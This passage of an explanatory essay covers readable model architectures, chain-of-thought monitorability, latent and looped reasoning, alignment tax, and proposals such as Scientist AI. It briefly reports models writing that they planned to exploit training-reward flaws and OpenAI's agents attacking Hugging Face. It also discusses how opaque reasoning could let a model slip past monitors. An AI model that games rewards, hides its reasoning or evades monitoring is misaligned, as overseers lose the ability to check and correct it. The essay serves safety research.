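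They tested the idea on models with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated that change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models evidently represent some of the same things in corresponding ways, but two edits can't show that the sparse model captures everything the dense one does.

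Gao and colleagues say it will be infeasible to train a frontier model with sparse weights or to fully interpret one through bridges. They suggest bridging to a frontier model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. They also suggest building a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's ability. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs by the rule C = 6ND. If the penalty of 100 to 1,000 times stayed the same at that scale, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than the roughly 10^25 used for a recent flagship model.

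### Why the cheap designs leave so much unread

| Design | Largest model tested | Measured cost | What people can read | What stays hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | close to zero | more of the neurons' strongest responses | weaker signals |
| Backpack | 170 million parameters | 37% more parameters, worse grammar | what each word contributes | why each word gets its weight |
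| Steerling | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters, uncertain effect on loss | which named concepts affect a token's score | how the model computes the concepts |
| Weight-sparse transformer | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | whole circuits for simple tasks | circuits for complex tasks |

The three designs with smaller penalties for readability each leave the model a way around the restriction. SoLU has LayerNorm, Steerling has the remainder, and a Backpack has an ordinary transformer that sets the weights. Performance fell when researchers closed that route in SoLU and Steerling, and the weight-sparse design, which restricts almost everything, has by far the largest penalty. This pattern fits the idea that superposition is useful to a network. It also means that a small measured penalty is weak evidence that readability requires little sacrifice,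 unless researchers have checked that the unreadable route is closed.

It is unclear whether models become easier or harder to read as they grow. SoLU's benefit was smallest in the largest model tested, whereas all four of Guide Labs' interpretability measures improved with compute. But those measures mostly test whether the concept module works as designed, for example whether it detects the labelled concepts, rather than how well people understand the model.

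None of the four designs has become standard in language models with published architectures. The architectures of the leading proprietary models are secret, so outsiders can't rule out that one uses something similar. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions of dollars more on a model that performed no better, even if it were far easier to interpret.

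### Interpreting ordinary models after training

The main alternative is to interpret an ordinary model after training, which adds nothing to the cost of training it and works with whatever architecture developers choose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer transformer by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few readable features. Researchers have since applied related methods to production models, but tracing how features interact is difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature typically combines many neurons, which can make circuits too large to analyse. Gao and colleagues cite one method whose circuits had thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections, and another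 that could not fully explain where attention heads attend. They add that such circuits may partly reflect the researchers' chosen description instead of the model's own mechanism. Some of the difficulty may come from the tools, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of ordinary models describe the models' activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If that holds widely, researchers may be able to trace more of an ordinary model's behaviour without a second network or a special architecture, although a short list of neurons is useful only if people can tell what each one means.

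## Will models keep reasoning in text that people can read?

Most leading language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Developers can read these steps without adopting an architecture designed to be readable or tracing circuits after training. But reading them is useful only because transformers have to write to reason at length, and several newer designs loosen or remove that requirement.

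### Why long computations pass through text

In a standard transformer, each layer works from the output of the layer below, and attention lets it use that layer's output for earlier tokens too. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down. The model can carry a result from the top layer to the bottom one only by writing a token, which it then reads as new input.

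If a model with 100 layers answers immediately, its longest chain of dependent steps is 100 layers long. A longer question doesn't lengthen the chain, because the model processes the question's tokens in parallel. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can run through all 100 layers for each of them and once more for the answer, for a total of 100,100 layers.

Each time the model's computation returns to the first layer, it passes through a single token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 262,000 conveys at most 18 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Later tokens can still look up vectors from earlier ones through attention, so the model has other memory, but only text lets it start again from the first layer with a finished result.

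Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, counted in elementary operations:

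depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector and S the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms appear because a computer can add n numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds. With 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 262,144 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 8,700, and doubling the length of the text adds only 100 to it.

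Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and developers have mostly let models write more text rather than increase their depth. The researchers deliberately left clarity out of the measure. They count a token as a readable step if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, even if later training has made the text hard to follow.

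### A useful but fragile property

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued that developers should try to keep models' reasoning readable. They distinguished a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. A transformer must use text as working memory when a task is hard enough. Because it learned language from human writing, it tends to use words as people do, so people can usually follow its reasoning.

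The need to write out reasoning on hard tasks matters for safety because many of the most dangerous actions, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning. On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning anyway, which is still useful but less dependable. Developers have already caught models writing that they intended to exploit flaws in their training rewards.

The argument has two limits that better ways of reading the text cannot fix. A chain of thought can leave out reasoning the model did in its vectors, so harmless text is not strong evidence that the model is safe. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning, and as models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning out.

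Korbak and colleagues say that people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading its text is fragile, because ordinary development decisions could weaken it. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the text drift away from normal English. Training models to write reasoning that looks good might make the text a less faithful record of that reasoning. In either case, the model would still depend on the text to reason, but the text would be less informative. A new architecture could remove that dependence.

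### Coconut: feeding vectors back

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in December 2024. An ordinary language model turns its final vector into a score for each possible token, picks one and uses that token as its next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the final vector itself as the next input. After a set number of these steps, it returns to writing text.

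Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that stays in a model's internal vectors. A 100-layer model that took 1,000 latent reasoning steps before answering could run through 100,100 layers in sequence before producing any text people could read.

Hao's team tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles:

| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut | Average steps generated (written / Coconut) |
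|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 / 8.2 |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.5 / 9.0 |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 / 14.2 |

Coconut did best on ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through a network of relations. Hao's team suggested that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. On mathematics, Coconut needed a third as many steps as written reasoning but was clearly less accurate.

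Training was difficult. The researchers began with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time. Without this gradual replacement, the score on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, slightly lower than the score with no reasoning. Each vector also depends on the one before, so the model has to compute them in order even during training.

### Recurrent depth: looping the layers

In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model still writes a token after every pass, but it can do much more computation between tokens. Users can change the number of repetitions without retraining the model.

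The team trained the model on 800 billion tokens, varying the number of loops around an average of 32. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops. Two early runs failed. In one, the vectors for all the tokens became nearly identical, and in the other, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate helped fix these problems.

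The finished model scored 42% on GSM8K with 32 loops and 0% with one. After 180 billion training tokens, it had scored 10%, compared with 2% for an ordinary model of the same size and training length. The looped model used far more compute per token, so this comparison doesn't show that looping is efficient. The model also wrote out its steps in these tests, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

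### The strongest results of 2026

Latent reasoning has started to catch up with written reasoning in somewhat larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier methods fell behind written reasoning above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. Their method, LOTUS, closed the gap at 3 billion. It loops the model over several blocks of vectors to refine them all at once, which made the thinking phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster than writing the steps out.

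LOTUS still depends on text during training, because each vector has to predict a token from a correct written solution. Perhaps as a result, the researchers could recover the reasoning steps by converting the finished vectors back into words. A latent model's reasoning can therefore sometimes be read, but LOTUS's training directly pushed its vectors to stay close to text, which training only for correct answers would not do.

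Results for looping are mixed. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) found that running a block r times does about as much for performance as r^0.46 separate blocks. Four runs therefore match about 1.9 separate blocks but use as much compute as four. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performed like an ordinary 580-million-parameter model but needed as much training compute as a 1-billion-parameter one.

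Results look better for models that use only two loops. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), mixture-of-experts models with two loops had a higher average score across eight benchmarks than ordinary models at equal compute, at all four sizes tested, from 0.15 to 1 billion parameters. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports that two loops nearly matched the best ordinary models while storing substantially fewer parameters. The smallest models in *Loop the Loopies!* trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times Chinchilla's ratio, which may favour looping because more data adds little at that point. Chen and colleagues also measured only a small compute penalty for running a block twice, which suggests that a little looping wastes almost no compute.

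### What leading models are known to use

No leading model is known to replace its written reasoning with vectors, as Coconut does. But some have greater depth than a plain transformer. GLM-5.4 repeats layers, so each token passes through 106 in all, and Sheffield and colleagues find that the running state in Kimi K3's linear attention also increases its depth per layer.

OpenAI's Astra is the most disputed case. In September 2026, shortly before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI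 researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*.

If that figure is right, Astra still has to write during long computations. A calculation that needed 1,000 tokens from GPT-4 because of its depth would need roughly 500 or more from Astra. But doubling the depth is a large change by the standards of recent models. Sheffield and colleagues equate it to years of normal growth, and they think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

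Astra can also do much more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning in text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

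In OpenAI's own tests, a monitoring program got less information from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more. The institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

The cause is uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write nothing. Training probably explains some of the change, because the time horizon rose almost ninefold while depth rose perhaps two- or threefold at most. But the two needn't rise in proportion, since a problem that takes a person ten times as long may not require ten times as many sequential steps.

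### Is text a structural prior?

Reasoning in text fits only part of the definition of a structural prior, because the requirement did not come from a belief that language is the best medium for thought. The transformer's designers wanted to process all the tokens of a training text at once, which is possible only if no token has to wait for the top layer to finish with the previous one. This limits the depth of computation, and written reasoning later turned out to be a way around that limit.

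Reasoning in text still affects models much as a prior does. The standard architecture forces long computations to go through tokens, which is a hard constraint. The tendency to use those tokens with their ordinary meanings is a soft preference that models learn in pretraining and that further training can weaken. Keeping the architecture therefore guarantees that a model will write something during a long computation, but not that people will understand it.

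Some newer designs would still produce text but no longer require the model's reasoning to pass through it. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, which passes vectors from one step to the next alongside the words it writes. A model like this could write fluent reasoning while doing much of the work in those vectors, which people can't read as text.

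Diffusion models, which refine many tokens together over several rounds, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that Google's DiffusionGemma has 28.6 times the opaque depth of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

### The case that text will last

Developers have a great deal of text for training models to reason, because pretraining data includes proofs, worked solutions and arguments. There is no similar collection of useful vectors, and Coconut and LOTUS both had to learn from written steps first.

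Text also makes training faster. When a training program already has the whole text, it can compute the loss for every token in one parallel pass. With latent steps, it has to compute the vectors one after another. The advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model must generate its own attempts one token at a time, but the program can still train on each finished attempt in a single pass.

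Reasoning in text is also easier to train with reinforcement learning than latent reasoning. The model samples many written attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector straight back into itself instead of writing a token, and that vector has no probability to raise. *SLPO* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard methods don't carry over to latent reasoning, and proposes a substitute. Reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, so a design that can't use it well is at a large disadvantage.

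Developers also have practical reasons to want readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that it helps reveal faulty tests and bugs in the software around a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

### The case that it will not

The priors that lasted best at large scale mostly reduced the computation needed for each example. Written reasoning increases it, because a model has to run all its layers for every token, including those that only make a sentence grammatical. The more a model is used, the more replacing written reasoning would save. Kahn reports that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the price of leading models.

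Text's training advantages may also be temporary, because they come from problems with the current methods for training models to reason without it. LOTUS has already removed the accuracy gap at one model size. Looping avoids most of these training problems because a looped model still writes tokens that a program can reward. Looping also helps when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues note that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, and in their tests looping was a better use of compute when they had to reuse a fixed set of text.

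Looping also has no natural stopping point. A developer can go from one loop to two, then to four, and each step may seem to trade a little readability for a useful gain. Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if everyone kept readable architectures, but each may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't. IAPS calls the disadvantage of keeping a readable architecture the "monitorability tax", which is a form of alignment tax.

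Written reasoning seems likely to survive the next few years, because nobody has shown that latent reasoning can match it in a large model trained with reinforcement learning. Moderate looping seems likely to spread. But readable text could become less informative even if architectures stay the same, as models solve harder problems before they need to write anything. The evidence from Astra supports this, though it is uncertain.

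### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific public statements, but they do not rule out a change of architecture. Pachocki writes that the company has tried to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning, so that training does not directly reward them for hiding anything in it. Pachocki also says that OpenAI's ability to rely on the technique is "progressively diminishing", partly because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and tools, and the company has to supervise those messages.

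In the system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It does not say where the limit is. It adds that monitoring could examine a model's internal activity instead of its chain of thought. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise even if its models stopped reasoning in readable text.

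The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2026. The brief calls the harm to monitoring "a significant con of latent reasoning architectures", at least until other methods offer similar insight. It suggests that developers might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much less legible. However, it says that other considerations may override its recommendations.

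Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The word "redline" fits what safety researchers expect better than it fits the published commitments. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider readability when choosing an architecture and to document the decision, but explicitly allowed for trade-offs.

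More disclosure would at least let outsiders see how far developers have moved. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence about how their designs and training methods affect monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret architecture could report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. OpenAI's figure for Astra falls short of this because it compares Astra with GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has never published.

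## What does the record predict for alignment methods tied to an architecture?

A safety method tied to an architecture works only while developers keep using that architecture. Examples include readable transformers and monitoring a model's written reasoning. How long developers keep such methods depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the extra compute, money or time an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses.

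The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes paying this tax from reducing it, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. Developers might pay it because someone persuades them to or because their rivals agree to do the same. Researchers can reduce the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use, as Christiano explained in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020).

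Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* also makes competitiveness a requirement for alignment research. An aligned system should need little more data or compute than the best unaligned one, and the method should not force developers to use particular techniques. Ideally, the overhead becomes a smaller share of the total as systems become more capable, shrinking towards zero. By this standard, a method that requires a special architecture has a problem even if it adds little compute.

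### The pessimistic argument

The history of structural priors suggests a short argument against these methods:

1. Developers drop constraints that reduce performance.
2. Alignment methods tied to an architecture are constraints that reduce performance.
3. Therefore developers will drop them.

Developers have kept some constraints that reduce performance. Image patches lose a little accuracy and tokenisers make models worse at handling individual letters, but developers keep both because they save so much compute. This is only mildly encouraging, because a safety constraint usually saves no compute. Stockfish's readable, hand-written evaluation is a closer parallel, and its developers deleted it even though it still helped very slightly. However, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. If so, at least one leading developer has given something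 up for readability, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

Written reasoning currently makes models more accurate, so not every such method reduces performance. Among the readable architectures, the measured penalty ranges from almost nothing to a 1,000-fold increase in compute, although the designs with the smallest penalties leave much of the model unread. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how large the penalty is and whether it grows with scale.

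### How long a constant tax delays a developer

Suppose a constrained model needs k times as much compute as an ordinary model to reach the same performance, and the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold each year. The constrained model can match today's best ordinary model once budgets have grown by a factor of k, which takes

delay = ln k / ln g years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This uncertainty matters little here because the delay for k = 10 ranges only from 1.3 to 1.7 years.

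A larger slowdown is possible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories have expanded faster than the world's total supply of compute and may not be able to continue for much longer. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so the table includes that rate too.

| Compute multiplier k | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 2.5 |
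|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

If the 1,000-fold penalty for weight-sparse transformers stays the same at frontier scale, it therefore amounts to about three to four years of progress at the current rate. That is shorter than a factor of 1,000 might suggest, but still a long time for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

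The formula leaves out improvements in training methods. If these helped both kinds of model equally, the delay would be shorter, because everyone would need less compute each year. But most engineers work on ordinary transformers, and some of their improvements may not work on the other kind of model.

It also leaves out the cost of running the model. If the constrained model needs k times as much compute per answer, the developer has to charge more or earn less for as long as rivals sell an equally capable ordinary model.

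A developer with a fixed budget has to wait much longer. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money buys ten times the compute after 5.8 years.

### What a worse exponent would do

The tax grows if the constraint lowers the scaling exponent. Suppose the removable part of an ordinary model's loss falls as C^(−a) and the constrained model's falls as C^(−0.9a), an exponent 10% lower. Let C be compute in multiples of a budget at which the two perform equally. The constrained model then needs compute C′ such that

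C′^(0.9a) = C^a, so C′ = C^(1/0.9) ≈ C^1.11

The compute multiplier is C′/C, or about C^0.11. A thousandfold rise in compute, which takes 4.3 years at the current rate, makes the multiplier 2.15 times as large, and a millionfold rise makes it 4.6 times as large.

This is a fairly mild penalty. Each year of frontier progress adds about six weeks to the delay, so a constrained model that began five months behind would be about eleven months behind after 4.3 years. Larger differences in the exponent are far worse. If the constraint halved the exponent, a thousandfold rise in compute would make the multiplier a thousand times as large, and no plausible amount of compute would be enough to keep up.

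To find out which case applies, researchers would train both designs at several budgets, tune each separately, and plot the multiplier against compute. On log-log axes, an exponent 10% lower gives a line with a slope of 0.11 instead of a flat one.

The slope is hard to measure because even a hundredfold range of compute, at a slope of 0.11, changes the multiplier by a factor of only 1.67. Given the compute exponent of about 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues, that is a difference of about 8% in the removable loss. The researchers would also have to assume the same unremovable loss for both designs, because separate fits can give values that differ by more than the whole effect, as Guide Labs' fits did.

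SoLU with LayerNorm comes closest to showing a penalty that doesn't grow with scale, since it performed like a standard model of nearly the same size up to 50 billion parameters. Weight-sparse transformers are estimated to need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as standard models, but the estimate doesn't show how that multiple changes with scale. That rate of change is probably the most useful missing number in this debate, because a constant multiple of 100 would call for different research than one that keeps growing.

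### How a safety constraint differs from a structural prior

Many structural priors lost part of their value once models could learn the same regularities from data. A safety constraint can't become redundant in this way, because its purpose is not to raise accuracy. But this also means developers don't gain accuracy by adopting it, and even convolution, which did improve accuracy, lost its place as the default.

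A model may also fail to learn from data the property that an architectural constraint provides. Molecular networks could learn rotational symmetry because it lowered their training loss, but next-token prediction does not reward a model for having internals that people can understand. Developers who drop an architecture designed to be readable can therefore expect to lose that readability.

An approximate version may not be enough for alignment, although PET's approximate symmetry was good enough for most purposes. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. If a model attempts 1,000 of them, about ten get through, and more will get through if the model can predict which ones the monitor misses. *Desiderata for AI alignment* calls for secure methods because software that works well enough most of the time often breaks when an adversary attacks it.

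Finally, laws or customers can require a safety property, whereas developers have always been free to leave convolution out of an image model. Credit scoring offers a partial precedent. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Some lenders therefore use simple scorecards that they can explain, while others use more complex models and compute the explanations afterwards. The law secured explanations of a sort without preserving a particular architecture.

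The last difference gives the best reason for optimism, but rivals need not comply. A national law does not bind developers abroad, and a customer who wants a safer model does not stop another from buying a stronger one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, set a rough limit on how much a compliant developer can give up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. At fivefold growth a year, a compute multiplier of 2.2 to 2.6 causes the same delay. A leading developer that accepted a larger multiplier without spending more would fall behind open-weight models.

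This comparison is crude, since the gap between open and closed models covers one kind of ability and depends on more than compute. It still suggests that a company could voluntarily accept a multiplier of 1.25, while a multiplier of 10 would need enforcement across most of the world's large developers.

### AI services and the pull towards agents

Some proposals restrict how a whole AI system is organised rather than the connections inside a network. They separate the part that holds knowledge from the part that acts.

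In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. A translation service, for example, could become superhuman and stay safe. Agents would be one kind of product, and progress would not depend on them. Drexler maintains that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" over services, and that the services model sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. If that is right, the alignment tax is zero, and competition would not push developers away from the design. Drexler concedes that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

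In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against a similar idea from Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed AI that works like Google Maps, recommending a route and leaving the driving to people. Gwern's economic objection is that people slow the system down. If human review takes up half of a trading program's decision time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed unless the reviewer is removed. Chess players who worked with engines went through a similar transition, first using the engine to check their own moves, then choosing among its suggestions, and from about 2007 increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

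Gwern's other objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same resources. Gwern also gives a proof, described as trivial, that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

The history of structural priors shows the weakness in that proof. A fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional network can, so the best possible fully connected network is at least as good. But convolutional networks still did better when data was limited, because training could more easily find a good solution in the smaller set of functions they can represent. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes sufficient data. The economic objection doesn't depend on that assumption, and it seems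 stronger.

Gwern has mostly been right about what companies sell. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its services model still fitted reality quite well, even though language models had diverged far from anything the report had anticipated. He is partly right, since today's agents get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed text and use separate tools for parts of their work. But a few lines of code around the model are now enough to turn knowledge into action, and developers add them whenever it is profitable. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop this, but expects the pressure to remain.

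### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a stronger check on actions, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

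Checking actions with a verifier need not restrict the architecture of the model that proposes them. An ordinary transformer could write the plan or the control program, and the verifier would reject anything it could not certify. But the world model takes work to build, and the verifier blocks useful actions when no proof is available.

That drawback probably varies a great deal between tasks. Engineers already have good models of power grids and chemical plants, so a guarantee there could be worth having, but nobody has a comparable model of how a million readers will respond to a chatbot. A proof covers only what the world model includes, so a proof about the chatbot could be valid and still fail to rule out harm.

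### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that makes predictions about the world but has no goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. It would work as follows:

1. Software converts each source into a record of who claimed what. "Red is the best color" becomes a statement that a certain author wrote those words. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics count as facts.
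2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given these records. When someone has claimed X, one possible explanation that the Predictor must consider is that X is true.
3. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each.
4. Separate code decides whether to release the answer. It withholds any answer that the Predictor expects to raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the log-odds rise by 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would block it.

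The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed collection of data. Training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, learns partly from users' approval, which can teach it to flatter them.

Scientist AI is tied to a way of preparing data and to a restriction on training. It doesn't require an unusual network, so it isn't tied to an architecture in the way a weight-sparse transformer is. The restriction could be a significant drawback because it rules out rewarding a model for achieving results in the world, which is a natural way to train an agent. It might still allow rewarding correct proofs.

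### The safety bound

The central result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell by grouping randomly initialised Predictors by their loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R_shell and 1,000 for C_bad, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

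They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem does not assume independence, but the astonishing number relies on that assumption. One network makes all 10,000 judgements using the same parameters, so a single mistaken generalisation, such as treating encouraging words as harmless, could cause every error. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The argument therefore depends on how neural networks generalise, which researchers can test but the bound does not settle.

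LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its work means there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This refers to the training objective, under which a Predictor becomes both more accurate and safer as it comes closer to the honest probabilities. It does not mean that the alignment tax is zero. Measuring the tax would require comparing a Scientist AI with an ordinary model trained on the same compute, which the paper does not do. Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for converting sources in step 1, without an algorithm, and leave experimental tests to future work.

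LawZero has more funding than results so far. A paper listed on its research page tests whether ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes to their internal activity. This is relevant to safety but does not test Scientist AI. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the whole grant would cover less than three days of that spending. Even with a multiplier of 1, LawZero could not train a model to compete with the leading ones.

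### Applying the bitter lesson to alignment

Several researchers have drawn lessons for alignment from Sutton's essay or from the success of scaling, though not all the same ones. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presented Stephen McAleer's view that alignment techniques have to scale with the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning. McAleer's candidates include adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train on them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a similar position. It calls for ways to turn more compute into honesty, better monitoring and closer adherence to what people intend, and rejects the view that alignment is missing one clever idea. On this view, a fixed architectural constraint is the wrong kind of method, because more compute does not make it work better.

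adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, start from a different observation. Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable, so researchers should concentrate on the ones that do not. By this test, readable architectures are a good subject for research, since better prediction does not by itself make a model easier to read.

The two recommendations are compatible, because researchers can look for both a property that scale will not supply and a method that improves with compute. Weight-sparse transformers partly qualify, because their trade-off between readability and loss improved with size. Scientist AI is supposed to qualify too, since more compute should bring the Predictor closer to its target.

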